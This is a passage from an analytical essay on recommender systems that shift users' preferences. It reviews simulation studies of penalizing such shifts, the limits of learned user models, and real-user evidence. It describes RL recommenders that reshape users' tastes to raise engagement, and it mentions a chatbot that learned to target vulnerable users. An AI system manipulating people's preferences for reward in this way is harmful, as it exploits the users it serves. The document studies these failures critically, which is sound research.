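The simulated users' preferences change by a rule that Carroll and colleagues adapted from economics. In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021) model people as choosing the worldviews by which they will judge their own experiences. A person considering a new worldview asks what they would do if they held it, then judges that action partly by their present worldview, with weight λ, and partly by the new one, with weight 1 − λ. In the simulation λ is 0.9, so users hold mostly to their present preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe λ as capturing how open users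 are to change, but in the formula a higher λ makes them less open.

Suppose Maria's preferences are at 130°, she always picks her favorite item, and she is considering a move to 200°. If she expects her feed to contain items at both angles, staying is worth 1, because she will keep picking items at 130°. If she moved, she would pick items at 200°, which are worth 0.34 to her present self and 1 to her new self, so moving is worth 0.9 × 0.34 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.41, and she stays. If she instead expects only items at 200°, she will pick one whatever her preferences are, so staying is worth only 0.34 while moving is still worth 0.41, and she moves. The simulated users are noisier than this, but their recommender influences them in the same way, by changing what they expect to see.

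It can do this quickly, because users expect future feeds to exaggerate the current one. The share they expect for each item is its share of the current slate, cubed and rescaled, so a slate of 80% politics and 20% sport leads them to expect about 98% politics. Carroll and colleagues base this on availability bias, the tendency to judge things as more common when they come to mind easily.

The recommender also has an incentive to favor some preferences over others. The number β, which sets how closely choices follow preferences, has a peak of 1 at 80° and a higher peak of 4 at 270°. With even slates, a user at 80° gets an average value of about 0.45 per pick, and a user at 270° gets about 0.86. With a broad slate centered on the user, these averages are about 0.74 and 0.89. Users at 270° are therefore more predictable and yield more engagement, which fits Russell's account of why an algorithm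 might change its users. With random slates, most users drift 50° the other way, to the lower peak at 80°.

Carroll and colleagues chose this arrangement so that a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive, and they acknowledge that this may not happen in real settings. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often recommenders shift people's preferences for gain. They designed it to test whether a penalty works when recommenders do.

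They trained the recommenders with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update. The long-horizon versions used a discount factor of 0.99 and the myopic ones used 0. To make training easier, each recommender could choose from only six slates, all broad bell-shaped mixtures centered at different points on the circle. None of the six was the even slate, so a penalized recommender couldn't copy the random one. Each training run took less than half an hour on a laptop.

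### What the penalty changed

In the main comparison, Carroll and colleagues removed every source of estimation error by having the recommenders learn directly from interacting with the simulated users and calculating the scores exactly from the true rules of preference change. (They repeated the comparison with a user model learned from logs, which introduces errors.) Each number below is a total for one user, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs.

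| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Penalized myopic | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Penalized long-horizon | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement of the four, 31% more than the myopic one, but the worst scores on both baselines. By the end, it had moved most users' preferences into one small region of the circle. The items they picked would have had zero value on average under their initial preferences, and negative value under the preferences they would have developed with random slates.

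With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender's score rose from −0.08 to 6.21 when measured by users' initial preferences and from −1.09 to 4.57 when measured by their natural preferences. Plots also show users' preferences staying closer to both baselines.

The penalty reduced engagement by 2.21 points, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, which is hard to accept. The penalized recommender got less engagement than even the plain myopic one, so a company that adopted it would do worse than if it had never tried long-horizon training. Platforms like Kuaishou, which treat tiny rises in retention as large gains, would be unlikely to give up 30% of their engagement. The simulation was built so that shifting users' preferences raised engagement, and the penalty removed some of that gain. The loss might therefore be much smaller on a real platform, but the penalty would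 also have less to prevent there.

The last column is a weaker result than it looks. Carroll and colleagues regard the sum as a better stand-in for what users truly value than any of its three parts, and they use it to rank the recommenders. But the penalized recommenders were trained to maximize that same sum, so if training works at all, they should score higher on it than recommenders trained on engagement. The comparison shows that reinforcement learning can optimize the penalized objective in this small world, which was not guaranteed. It doesn't show that users are better off, because that depends on whether the two baselines are good standards, and the opera and gambling cases give reasons to doubt that they are. A stronger test would have scored the recommenders on something none of them had trained on, such as the angle between each user's final preferences and the baselines.

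The penalized long-horizon recommender still ranks first when each safe-shift score counts for only a quarter as much as engagement, with 7.98 against 7.88 for the penalized myopic recommender and 7.20 for the unpenalized long-horizon one. When each safe-shift score counts for a tenth as much, the unpenalized long-horizon recommender ranks first. So a designer can prefer the penalized recommender without weighting the three versions of the user exactly equally, but has to give the two absent versions substantial weight.

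The table also shows the weakness of a signed D. For the penalized long-horizon recommender, the distance from initial preferences is 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93, so its users picked items that suited their initial preferences better than their current ones. Their preferences must have shifted, because otherwise the two values would be equal. Some of the improvement therefore came from continuing to offer people what they used to like after their tastes had changed. For users whose preferences had shifted, the penalty gave the recommender a bonus for doing this, which a distance that can't fall below zero would not have done.

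### Why the myopic recommender shifts people too

The myopic recommender was not rewarded for later clicks, but it still scored only about 2 by users' initial and natural preferences. It moved users toward the same part of the circle as the long-horizon recommender, though less strongly.

The rule of preference change may explain why. The myopic recommender shows the slate predicted to do best right now, Maria takes it as a sign of what later slates will contain, and her preferences drift toward it. The recommender then chooses the next slate to fit her new preferences. If this moves her preferences toward 270°, her choices become more predictable and she values each pick more, which makes preferences in that region even more attractive. Any policy that adapts to users could start this kind of loop, even if training never rewarded the shift itself.

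Short horizons can also create incentives to influence people. A longer horizon lets a system benefit from slow influence, but Carroll and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, point out that it also makes the system account for harms that appear late. In their clickbait example, showing clickbait is always optimal for a myopic system but not for one that plans further ahead. They conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

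Penalizing the myopic recommender raised its safe-shift scores, but much less than penalizing the long-horizon one did. Oddly, its engagement also rose, from 5.71 to 6.20. The safe-shift scores improved less because the penalty at each step depends on the user's preferences at that step, which earlier slates have already determined, and on the item the user picks. A myopic recommender can lower the penalty by showing items that all three versions of Maria would like, but it doesn't consider how the current slate will change her later preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting behavior as somewhat arbitrary. A recommender has to look ahead to deliberately avoid shifting people's preferences, but looking ahead also gives it an incentive to shift them.

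### Penalties and limits

A recommender trained with a penalty will still shift people's preferences if the gain is large enough. Bob, from the earlier example, values conspiracy theories at −100 before the system converts him and at 100 afterwards. With equal weights, showing them to the converted Bob scores 100 − 100 − 100 = −100 per step. Doing nothing, which the unconverted Bob values at 10, scores 30, so the penalized system does nothing. If each safe-shift score is instead weighted at 0.4, showing them to the converted Bob scores 100 − 40 − 40 = 20 per step and doing nothing scores 10 + 4 + 4 = 18, so the system converts him if the horizon is long enough.

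Even equal weights fail if the conversion makes Bob keen enough. If he came to value the theories at 1,000, each step would score 800. This couldn't happen in the simulated platform, because every preference has length 1 and no item is worth more than 1 to anyone. Real people's enthusiasm varies widely, and those whose preferences have changed most may be the most enthusiastic. To prevent the problem, a designer would have to rescale preferences, which means deciding that a fanatic's enthusiasm counts for no more than a casual viewer's.

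A limit avoids this problem because it rules out any policy that exceeds it, however much engagement the policy earns. Kanwal and Tran set several limits besides their influence budget. One, *inner coherence*, limits conflict among the layers of a person's preferences, from passing urges to long-term commitments. They suggest measuring how much the actions favored by each layer differ, adding this up over time with a discount, and capping the total.

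Suppose that at eleven at night Maria would keep watching with probability 0.9 if she followed her urges, and 0.1 if she followed her plan to get enough sleep. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, one of the suggested measures, is 0 when two probability distributions agree and 1 bit when they have nothing in common. Here it is about 0.53 bits. An app that made such evenings routine would use up its allowance even if her taste in videos never changed. The 2022 penalty misses this conflict completely because u_t leaves out Maria's wish to be asleep. But the limit requires a separate estimate for each layer, and clicks mostly reveal the urges.

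Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) add an opposing objective to training in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, though it targets overuse rather than preference shifts. Their recommender has two parts. One earns a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses a point when the user rejects it. The other earns a point when the user avoids content and loses one when use is prolonged. In the version they recommend, called paired training, feedback to one part can also update the other.

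Their simulated users make decisions by combining a habitual system, which repeats what was rewarded before, with a goal-directed system, which plans ahead. The two systems learn in different ways, and over time short-term rewards can strengthen the habit until it overrides the user's plans. That is a preference shift on the narrow definition used here, because it changes which option the person will pick next. The researchers ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each kind of user and compared their design with a recommender whose two parts both optimized for engagement.

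With the engagement-only recommender, most users in a population surrounded by addictive content became addicted, meaning they chose short-term rewards too often. The two-part design reduced addiction and led more users to alternate between the app and healthier activities, but many of them eventually left the platform. Making the engagement part learn more slowly helped, and paired training made the balanced pattern more stable. The effect held when the number of content options rose from 4 to 16. Livella and colleagues say the design doesn't sacrifice engagement, but their three-page paper includes no engagement figures, so readers can't compare any loss of engagement with the 30% loss in the 2022 experiment.

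Users can also limit drift themselves. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) treats a person's opinion as a number between −1 and 1 that recommendations pull away from its innate value, and compares three ways of responding. A user can keep clicking at a fixed rate and accept the drift. A user can click less and less, which returns the opinion to its innate value but reduces the benefit of using the app to zero. Or a user can set a tolerance and cut back only as needed to stay within it. For example, if Sam's innate opinion is 0.1, the app recommends content at 0.8, and Sam tolerates a drift of 0.2, Sam's opinion settles between 0.1 and 0.3.

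In the long run, the third approach can always do at least as well as clicking less and less, because Sam can cut back sharply enough to get the same result. With a good choice of tolerance and of how sharply to cut back, it can do better while Sam still clicks at a moderate rate.

Here the tolerance is Sam's own, so a designer doesn't have to decide which version of Sam should judge. But Sam has to notice the drift and remember the original opinion, and people may be bad at both, especially when the change is slow. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) adds friends who also influence one another. In that model, users can still prevent drift in the long run, again by using the platform less. Users who keep clicking continue to enjoy the content but move permanently away from their innate opinions. The paper identifies conditions under which cutting back leaves a user better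 off overall, although in the limit the user in that comparison stops clicking altogether.

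## How far the learned user model can be trusted

In the comparison above, the recommenders trained on the simulated users and were scored using the true rules by which those users changed. A company would have neither, so it would have to train its recommender on a model learned from logs and use the same model to estimate the penalty. An error in the model could therefore train the recommender to act wrongly and also cause the penalty estimate to miss the problem.

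Carroll and colleagues' estimator works only if the designer knows the choice rule and users' clicks reflect their preferences in the way this rule describes. Past policies must also have shown users varied slates, and the new policy must not lead users into histories very unlike those in the logs.

### When the choice rule is wrong

Sam's click on politics from an even slate raised the belief that Sam is a politics fan from 0.5 to 0.73, assuming β = 1. If β = 4, politics fans make that click 98% of the time, and the same click raises the belief to 0.98. The difference comes entirely from the designer's assumption about how closely choices follow preferences.

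A network trained on choices makes different errors from the Bayes' rule calculation above. Suppose the true β is 1 but the designer has fixed it at 4. Of all users with Sam's record, 61% click politics on the next even slate, and the network has to match this figure while assuming that fans almost always click their own topic. It does so by assigning a probability of 0.61 that Sam is a politics fan, which predicts the click rate exactly but gets the preferences wrong. This probability can never rise above 0.74, however often Sam clicks politics on even slates, because real politics fans click sport about a quarter of the time and the network can only account for those clicks by being less certain that the user is a politics fan.

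A wrong β can also lead the network to infer a preference shift that never happened. Suppose sport fans never change, and the app permanently moves them from slates split evenly between sport and politics to slates that are 80% politics. Their politics clicks rise from 27% to 60%. If the network uses β = 4, it predicts that sport fans click politics on the new slates only 7% of the time. It can then match the 60% only by raising the estimated probability that these people are politics fans from 0.26 to 0.57, which would wrongly imply that the app had converted nearly a third of them.

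Held-out clicks can reveal the mistake if the slates vary. Suppose some users with Sam's record next see a slate of 80% politics. Of these users, 83% click politics, but the network with the wrong β predicts 63%. With that β, no single belief fits the clicks on both this slate and an even one. But if the logs contain only even slates, the wrong rule predicts clicks as well as the right one.

To test how much errors in the assumed choice model matter, Carroll and colleagues gave the estimator wrong values of β around the circle. Its estimates stayed close to the oracle's, though they got worse as the errors grew. The loss on held-out choices fell as the assumed model came closer to the true one, so they suggest using that loss to improve the choice model. The result is encouraging, but the logs had very varied slates, and the test kept the logit formula, so it doesn't cover cases where the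 formula itself is wrong, such as when clicks depend on an item's position or on impulse.

Clicking may also change what people like, but the simulated users' next state depends on the slate, not on the item they pick. A real user like Sam who clicks a political video by accident may become interested in politics. The network could learn such an effect because it reads clicks as well as slates, but nobody has tested the network on users who change this way. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they assume people have settled preferences at any given moment, and cite research on how actions create preferences.

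### When different preferences produce the same clicks

Even with a correct choice rule, different preferences can predict the same clicks, as described earlier. Suppose 73% of one group are politics fans at 0° and 27% are sport fans at 90°. On an even slate with β = 1, the group clicks politics 61% of the time. In a second group, every user is at 27°, so politics is worth 0.89 to each of them and sport 0.45. They also click politics 61% of the time. With one click per user, no analysis of the log can tell the two groups apart.

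Repeated choices help tell the two groups apart. After ten even slates, about 20% of the split group will have clicked politics three times or fewer, most of them sport fans, compared with only about 5% of the group at 27°. But this works only while preferences stay the same. If each person were a politics fan on a random 73% of evenings and a sport fan on the others, their clicks on even slates would look exactly like those of the people at 27°, however long the record. This is a serious problem for a method meant to detect change, because it could not tell daily swings in preference from fixed preferences using these clicks.

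Varied slates can distinguish these cases. On a slate of 80% politics, people who swing between topics click politics 83% of the time, as does the split group at first, while people at 27° click it 86% of the time. Detecting a difference that small with confidence takes roughly a thousand clicks, and the app must have shown such slates.

If the choice rule were unknown too, even more explanations would fit the same clicks. Suppose the share of a group's clicks that go to politics on even slates rises from 27% to 57%. If the choice rule is fixed, the group's preferences must have moved, but if the rule can also change, the rise might come from a redesign that made political posts larger. More clicks of the same kind would not show which explanation is right. Carroll and colleagues therefore consider a known choice model, or a comparable assumption, almost necessary.

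The experiments also assume that the designer knows every item's position on the circle. Platforms usually learn item vectors from the same clicks that reveal users' preferences, and *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) warns that changes in users may bias these estimates. For example, if an app shifts many sport fans' interest to politics, their histories contain both topics. A system that places items close together when the same people click them would then move politics and sport closer, and these users would look like people who had always liked both.

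Stronger assumptions about how people change make it easier to recover their preferences. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) assumes biased assimilation, in which people's response to content depends on how well it fits the views they already hold. It gives conditions under which a designer can recover a user's initial preferences from their reactions to recommendations. But the designer has to assume the correct rule for how preferences change, which the learned user model was supposed to infer.

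### The logs behind the tests

Carroll and colleagues generated 10,000 ten-step histories and used 7,500 for training and 2,500 for testing. In half of them, the recommender picked slates at random from 72 kinds, each a narrow or broad cluster around one of 36 directions on the circle. In the other half, it showed the even slate 80% of the time and one of the 72 kinds at random otherwise.

These logs are much easier to learn from than a real platform's would be. The slates never depended on what the user had clicked, so the data resembles a randomized experiment, in which any systematic difference between people who saw different slates is an effect of the slates. On a real app, the people who see a lot of politics are mostly people who clicked on politics, so the model has to separate the effect of the slates from the interest that led to them. It can use the click history to do this, but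 it can't adjust for other information the policy used if the log doesn't record it.

In the first test, the network read part of each held-out history and estimated the user's preferences at the next step nearly as well as the oracle did. A separate network estimated initial preferences from later behaviour, and its estimates were also close to the oracle's.

The next test asked how users' preferences would develop under the random recommender. In the paper's plots, the forecast for 1,000 simulated histories looks similar to how the preferences of 1,000 users actually developed. Carroll and colleagues point out that the network had no data from this recommender, but the test was still mild because roughly 540 of the 10,000 logged histories were exactly what the random recommender would have produced. Half of the logs mostly showed even slates, and in that half the chance that all ten slates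 were even is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. They built the logs this way to represent a platform that has already deployed something close to its safe policy.

In a harder test, the network had to predict what the preferences of users who had interacted with the logged policies would have been if they had seen random slates from the start. It did somewhat worse than in the other tests. Carroll and colleagues say this is likely because the network starts from an approximate estimate of initial preferences and has to predict changes under a policy other than the one in the logs. The penalty depends on these predictions of preferences under random slates whenever it compares a user with their natural shift.

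### How the model scored four recommenders

To test whether these errors matter for the penalty, Carroll and colleagues compared four long-horizon recommenders. Two trained directly on the simulated users, one with the penalty and one without. The other two trained only on the learned model's predictions. In each cell below, the first number is the true score and the second is the learned model's estimate.

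| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized, trained on users | 7.49 / 5.58 | −0.08 / 1.28 | −1.09 / 2.05 | 6.33 / 8.91 |
| Penalized, trained on users | 5.28 / 5.42 | 6.21 / 5.57 | 4.57 / 3.88 | 16.05 / 14.87 |
| Unpenalized, trained on model | 6.40 / 6.49 | −1.24 / −0.80 | −1.83 / 1.48 | 3.36 / 7.17 |
| Penalized, trained on model | 5.48 / 5.78 | 5.61 / 4.94 | 4.43 / 4.41 | 15.52 / 15.15 |

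The learned model correctly scored both penalized recommenders far above both unpenalized ones, but it reversed the order of the two penalized ones. It gave 15.15 to the one trained on the model's predictions and 14.87 to the other, while their true scores were 15.52 and 16.05. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the estimates keep the policies in their true order, which holds when comparing a penalized recommender with an unpenalized one, but not across all four. The estimates were good enough to show that the penalty helps, but not to choose between two close candidates.

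The learned model's errors were largest for the recommenders that shifted users most, and they made those recommenders look better than they were. The unpenalized recommender trained on users scored 8.91 under the model, but its true score was 6.33. The model estimated the value of that recommender's users' picks, judged by their natural preferences, at +2.05, when the true value was −1.09. A designer who relied on the model to reject any recommender with a negative score on this measure would have accepted this one.

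The model also estimated this recommender's engagement as 5.58 instead of 7.49. We would expect all three errors if the model's users moved less far toward 270° than the real users did. The distance D from the natural shift is engagement minus the natural-preference score, so D was 8.58 for this recommender, but the estimate was 3.53. For the penalized recommender trained on users, D was 0.71 and the estimate was 1.54. By this measure, the unpenalized recommender was about 12 times as far from the natural shift as the penalized one, but the model's estimates give a ratio of a little over 2.

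The logs probably explain much of this. A recommender that keeps showing slates near 270° creates histories that the logs don't contain. Even in the half of the logs without the even slates, if the recommender drew a new slate at each step, the chance of ten slates in a row centered within 30° of 270° is about 1 in 13 million. The network was trained on many individual slates from that part of the circle, but on hardly any user histories that stayed there. Logs can be varied overall and still contain few of the long runs of similar content that a recommender would use to change people's preferences.

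The model's error on the other unpenalized recommender was different and came mostly from the counterfactual estimate. The model put the natural-preference score at +1.48 when it was −1.83, which accounts for 3.31 of the 3.81 points by which it overestimated the total. Its estimates of engagement and the initial-preference score were nearly right.

Training on the model worked well for the penalized recommender, whose true total fell only from 16.05 to 15.52. Programs trained in a simulator often learn to exploit its mistakes, but these recommenders showed little sign of that, since the model overestimated their engagement by at most 0.3. A penalized recommender keeps its users closer to the random-slate course, which the logs cover well, so the model should be more accurate for it. The model was least reliable for auditing an unpenalized recommender, where an overly favorable score would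 do the most harm.

### What a guarantee would need

We can calculate how accurate the model would have to be to guarantee its scores. The *total variation distance* between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If the model predicts that 68% of users will click politics and 61% do, the distance is 0.07. Suppose the model's prediction for the next step is within total variation distance ε of the truth on every history the new policy creates.

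Imagine running a real user and a simulated copy side by side under the new policy, and making their random choices coincide as often as the two distributions allow. At each step they part with probability at most ε, so the chance that they have parted by step t is at most tε. While they are together, they get the same score. Once they have parted, their scores at a step can differ by at most 2, because each lies between −1 and 1. The expected scores at step t therefore differ by at most 2tε, and over ten steps the totals differ by at most

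2ε (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 110ε

With ε = 0.01, a ten-step score could be off by 1.1 points. That is about as large as the unpenalized recommender's natural-preference score of −1.09, so it would be hard to tell whether that score was negative. The model was off by 3.14 on that score, so ε must have been at least 0.029.

Over T steps the bound is T(T + 1)ε, so it grows with the square of the horizon. Over 100 steps, the total must lie between −100 and 100, so the bound is uninformative once ε is above about 0.02. A person who picks ten videos an evening reaches 100 steps in ten days. The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that every error pushes the same way and that a user who diverges from the copy never returns to its path. Errors in different directions would partly cancel, but the errors for the unpenalized recommender trained on users all pointed the same way.

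To use the bound, a designer would have to measure ε. The histories that matter don't exist until the new policy is running, so the designer would first have to try it on some real users. Even then, the clicks wouldn't reveal the lowest penalty a model could achieve. In the earlier example, a network with the right belief had an average penalty of 0.670 and one with an exaggerated belief had 0.684. The oracle in a simulation shows that 0.670 is the lowest possible value, but a designer who sees 0.684 on a real platform can't tell how much of it comes from the model's error and how much from the randomness of people's choices. Comparing predicted and actual click rates for groups of similar users can show that the model is wrong, but it can't show that the model is within ε on every history, because most histories occur only once.

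Preferences are a harder problem, because the safe-shift scores depend on them directly and so ε has to cover them too. If the model describes the split group as the group at 27°, or the reverse, its error on the next even slate is zero. Its error about preferences is 1, the largest possible, because nobody in one group has the preferences of anyone in the other. An item about politics, for example, is worth 0.73 on average to the split group and 0.89 to the group at 27°. Kanwal and Tran propose a fallback that a designer can measure, which compares choices in one fixed situation. But if that situation is a single even slate, the comparison can't distinguish these groups either. Any guarantee about hidden preferences is therefore conditional on the choice rule and on logs that rule out the alternatives.

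Off-policy estimation can evaluate a new policy without a user model by reweighting logged sessions to resemble those the new policy would have produced. According to *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025), such estimates are reliable only when the reward of interest matches the logged behaviour. The method therefore can't estimate safe-shift scores, because no log records how much Sam would have valued an item under preferences that Sam never had.

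### Testing simulated users against real people

The 2022 tests involved no real people. Since 2025, several groups have compared simulated users with real ones. Their results are weak evidence of the 2022 estimator's accuracy, because most of their simulators are language models that imitate a user, while the estimator is a network that infers preferences through a choice rule. But the results show that it is hard to simulate people well enough to test a recommender on them.

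*UserArena* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests simulators in two ways on 64,729 shopping sessions from a large Asian e-commerce platform. In *replay*, the simulator sees the real state at each step and predicts the user's next action. In *rollout*, it acts by itself until the session ends, so its early mistakes affect later steps. The near-oracle result in the 2022 paper comes from a replay test, but the forecast of a new policy's effects and the penalty both depend on rollouts.

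Zhao and colleagues also simulated two recommendation policies that the platform had compared in a live A/B test. The simulator they trained themselves estimated the real difference between the policies more accurately than the others they tested. This comparison covers only one A/B test, and even the best estimate could still be inaccurate.

*Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) compares its simulator with more experiments, 55 past A/B tests on a food recommendation platform. The simulator has one language-model user for each real user, created from information available before the test. Its results for the average number of pages visited correlated better with the real ones than those of earlier simulators. This was a rank correlation, which measures whether the simulator gets the order right and ignores the size of each effect.

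In a separate trial, Bougie and colleagues used the simulator to choose a recommender's settings and then deployed them. The average share of items that users viewed rose from 0.521 to 0.589, and satisfaction rose from 3.82 to 4.24. So a simulator can be accurate enough to raise engagement, but it may still be too inaccurate to detect a change in what people want, since the same increase could come from serving existing tastes or from changing them.

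Predicting single actions remains hard. *AlignUSER* (2026) reports a simulator that correctly predicts the next action in shopping sessions 51% of the time, compared with about 22% for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The bound allows a per-step error of around 1%, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the simulator's accuracy, because a simulator can give the right probabilities and still often guess wrong about a random choice.

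Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, tested eleven language models on three months of logs from 200 users of the short-video platform Kuaishou. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.55 out of 100 on a combined measure. Three human annotators given the same kind of information averaged 56.11 on a sample of the tasks. Both scores are low, which suggests that much of people's behaviour can't be predicted from their logs. Newer models may do better, but giving the tested models longer histories, up to 128,000 tokens, didn't consistently help.

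For preference shifts, the way these models failed matters more than their average score. They overpredicted likes, purchases and other positive actions by 40 to 60%, while real users responded positively less than 10% of the time. They also made simulated users too similar to one another. The ratio of variation in one person's behaviour over time to variation between people was about 0.29 for real users, but 0.7 or higher for simulated users. A designer testing a recommender on such a population would miss harm to a small minority, such as the vulnerable 2% of users whom a chatbot learned to single out in experiments by Williams and colleagues.

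Chen and colleagues also measured how much people's interests changed from day to day by comparing the categories of the items they interacted with. On a scale from 0 (the same categories) to 1 (entirely different ones), real users averaged 0.63 and users in a synthetic dataset averaged 0.17. Part of the real variation comes from the slates users were shown, so this isn't a measure of preference change. But a simulator with users as steady as the synthetic ones would make the natural shift look much smaller than it is, and a recommender that had no effect on preferences might then seem to be changing them.

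Simulated people also tend to be too cooperative. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulated and real customers of automated customer-service agents. The agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with real customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones, who volunteered information, put up with mistakes and never got really frustrated. As in the 2022 results, the simulation errors mostly made the system under test look better than it was. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between real people and 24 language-model simulators in coding and writing tasks, and partly closed it by combining simulators with complementary strengths.

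Few of these tests measure how a simulator behaves when the recommender differs from the one in its training data, which matters most for judging a new policy. Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026), in *ConvApparel*, call this kind of test *counterfactual validation*. They paid 897 people to shop for clothes by talking to a recommender, which was deliberately confusing and unhelpful in a fifth of the tasks. The bad recommender raised the average frustration rating from 0.06 to 0.16 and lowered satisfaction from 0.38 to 0.23. They then checked whether simulators reacted to unfamiliar recommender behaviour as people do. None was fully realistic, but simulators that used examples of real conversations adapted better than one that followed only written instructions. That supports learning user models from data, although the conversations averaged fewer than four turns and were only about shopping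 for clothes.

Other work suggests that simulators get worse when the policy changes. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) reports that simulators can then distort the distribution of behaviour, lose its diversity or break down entirely. In *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (2026), a simulator built from historical product data matched real outcomes better for products that had run under the simulated policy than for products that had run under a different one. Some of that gap is expected, because the second group's real outcomes didn't come from the simulated policy, so it isn't clear how much is simulator error.

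All of these tests compare behaviour or reported feelings, and most cover a single session. A direct test of a preference-shift forecast would take much longer. A platform could assign new users at random to two recommenders, record on the first day the model's forecast of how far the two groups' preferences will diverge, and months later show everyone the same varied set of slates. If the forecast were right, the groups' choices from those slates would differ by about the predicted amount. The test would still rely on the choice rule to turn clicks into preferences, but it would check the forecast on histories that the new recommender had created.

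## Evidence from real users and rival models of preference change

A platform that ran the test just described would learn whether its recommender shifts preferences, but researchers who study real users have mostly measured things that are easier to observe. Suppose an app starts recommending documentaries to Maria. She may watch more of them, rate them higher, become surer that a particular one is good, or tell a survey that she cares more about the environment. None of these is quite the same as picking documentaries more often than before from a slate like one she saw in January. The evidence on consumption and ratings is much better than the evidence on such choices.

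### Why people watch what a recommender suggests

Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, ran a six-month experiment on MovieLens, a free website that recommends films but doesn't stream them. A recommendation makes people consider a film they might not have thought of, and it also tells them that the system expects them to like it. To separate these two effects, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings for each user and divided them into sets of three with neighbouring predicted ratings. In each set, they randomly chose one film that the site could recommend, one that it would only ask about in a survey, and one that it would leave alone.

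When users visited, they saw the titles and posters of ten films and reported what rating they expected to give each one and how sure they were. The survey did not show the system's prediction, so it exposed people to a film without recommending it. The home page then showed eight top picks, all from the films that the site could recommend.

The main analysis covers 1,006 users. In the sets from which the site had shown at least one film, users watched about 1.2% of the films left alone, 1.4% of the survey-only films and 3.2% of those the site could recommend. The effect of exposure is uncertain because its estimate rises from 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points under a looser measure that counts any film the user rated. On both measures, recommending a film added more than one percentage point to the effect of exposure.

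The effects on beliefs were much smaller. On average, a recommendation didn't detectably change how sure users were about a film, or bring their expected rating closer to the system's prediction. It did affect users who had been very unsure. For someone at the top of the uncertainty scale, a recommendation lowered uncertainty by an estimated 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1 and brought the expected rating an estimated 0.055 closer to the prediction on a five-point scale. Such small changes could hardly double consumption by themselves. But Aridor and colleagues could only ask again about films that users hadn't watched yet, so the data left out the recommendations that had persuaded people most. Recommendations also increased visits to films' details pages by 4.5 percentage points on a base of 1.2%, while exposure alone didn't increase them. The revised paper, *The Informational Role of Online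 Recommendations* (2024), reports that information matters more than exposure, particularly for less experienced users.

In their model, Maria's knowledge of a film changes, but how much she would enjoy it doesn't. Carroll and colleagues' choice rule has no term for knowledge, so it would attribute the difference to her preferences. Users watched recommended films about 2.3 times as often as survey-only films with nearly the same predicted rating. An estimator with β = 1 that treated both films as simply "shown" would value the recommended film 0.83 higher (the natural logarithm of 2.3). On the circle of preferences, where no item is worth more than 1, that is the gap between a perfect match and an item about 80° away. The problem is smaller on a feed where every item carries the same endorsement, but many shops and streaming services mix top picks with ordinary listings.

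Trying one item can also teach people about similar ones. Aridor and colleagues found signs that watching a film made people more certain about similar films, and in their model people are more likely to watch films they are certain about. A man who would always have liked Korean thrillers, but has just seen his first, may go on to watch several more. In the logs this would look like a steady drift in taste. It counts as a preference shift on the narrow definition, since his next choices have changed, but the omniscient user described earlier would not show this shift.

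They found no such spread from recommendations that people didn't follow. This is some evidence against the 2022 paper's simulated users, who change in response to the slate regardless of what they pick from it. However, beliefs about films are only one part of what might change.

### Ratings that follow the system's rating

Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, ran three laboratory experiments on how a recommender's rating affects the user's own. In two of them, participants rated television programs right after watching them, and their ratings moved toward the one the system had shown them, an anchoring effect. The third experiment looked for the same effect within individual participants. The distortion in users' ratings was roughly proportional to the distortion in the system's. The effect also depended on how reliable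 people thought the system was, so participants weren't just repeating the last number they had seen.

A change in someone's rating might mean that they enjoyed the program more, or only that they chose a different number for the same enjoyment. Later work by the same group suggests that the choice of number explains part of the change. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius and colleagues compared ways of displaying predicted ratings and found that graphics distorted people's ratings less than numbers did, though no display removed the bias. One cause was that the prediction and the user's answer were on compatible scales. If the whole effect were a change in enjoyment, the display format shouldn't matter so much.

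When displayed predictions influence users' ratings, a recommender learns partly from its own output, a problem that *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* describes as contaminated input. Suppose Sam would give a sport video 3 stars, the app predicts 5, and Sam's rating moves a quarter of the way toward the prediction, to 3.5. The app now has evidence that Sam likes sport more than he does, and its prediction looks less wrong than it was. An analyst comparing ratings from before and after the app began displaying predictions would also see an apparent shift toward sport. Choices from known slates are therefore better data than ratings for estimating preference shifts.

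### Twenty years of Amazon book ratings

Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, looked for preference manipulation in a commercial system by asking whether it had become harder for Amazon's customers to change their tastes in books. Rystrøm applied Barrier-to-Exit, a measure that Rakova and Chowdhury had proposed and tried out on MovieLens, to about 51 million public ratings from 1998 to 2018.

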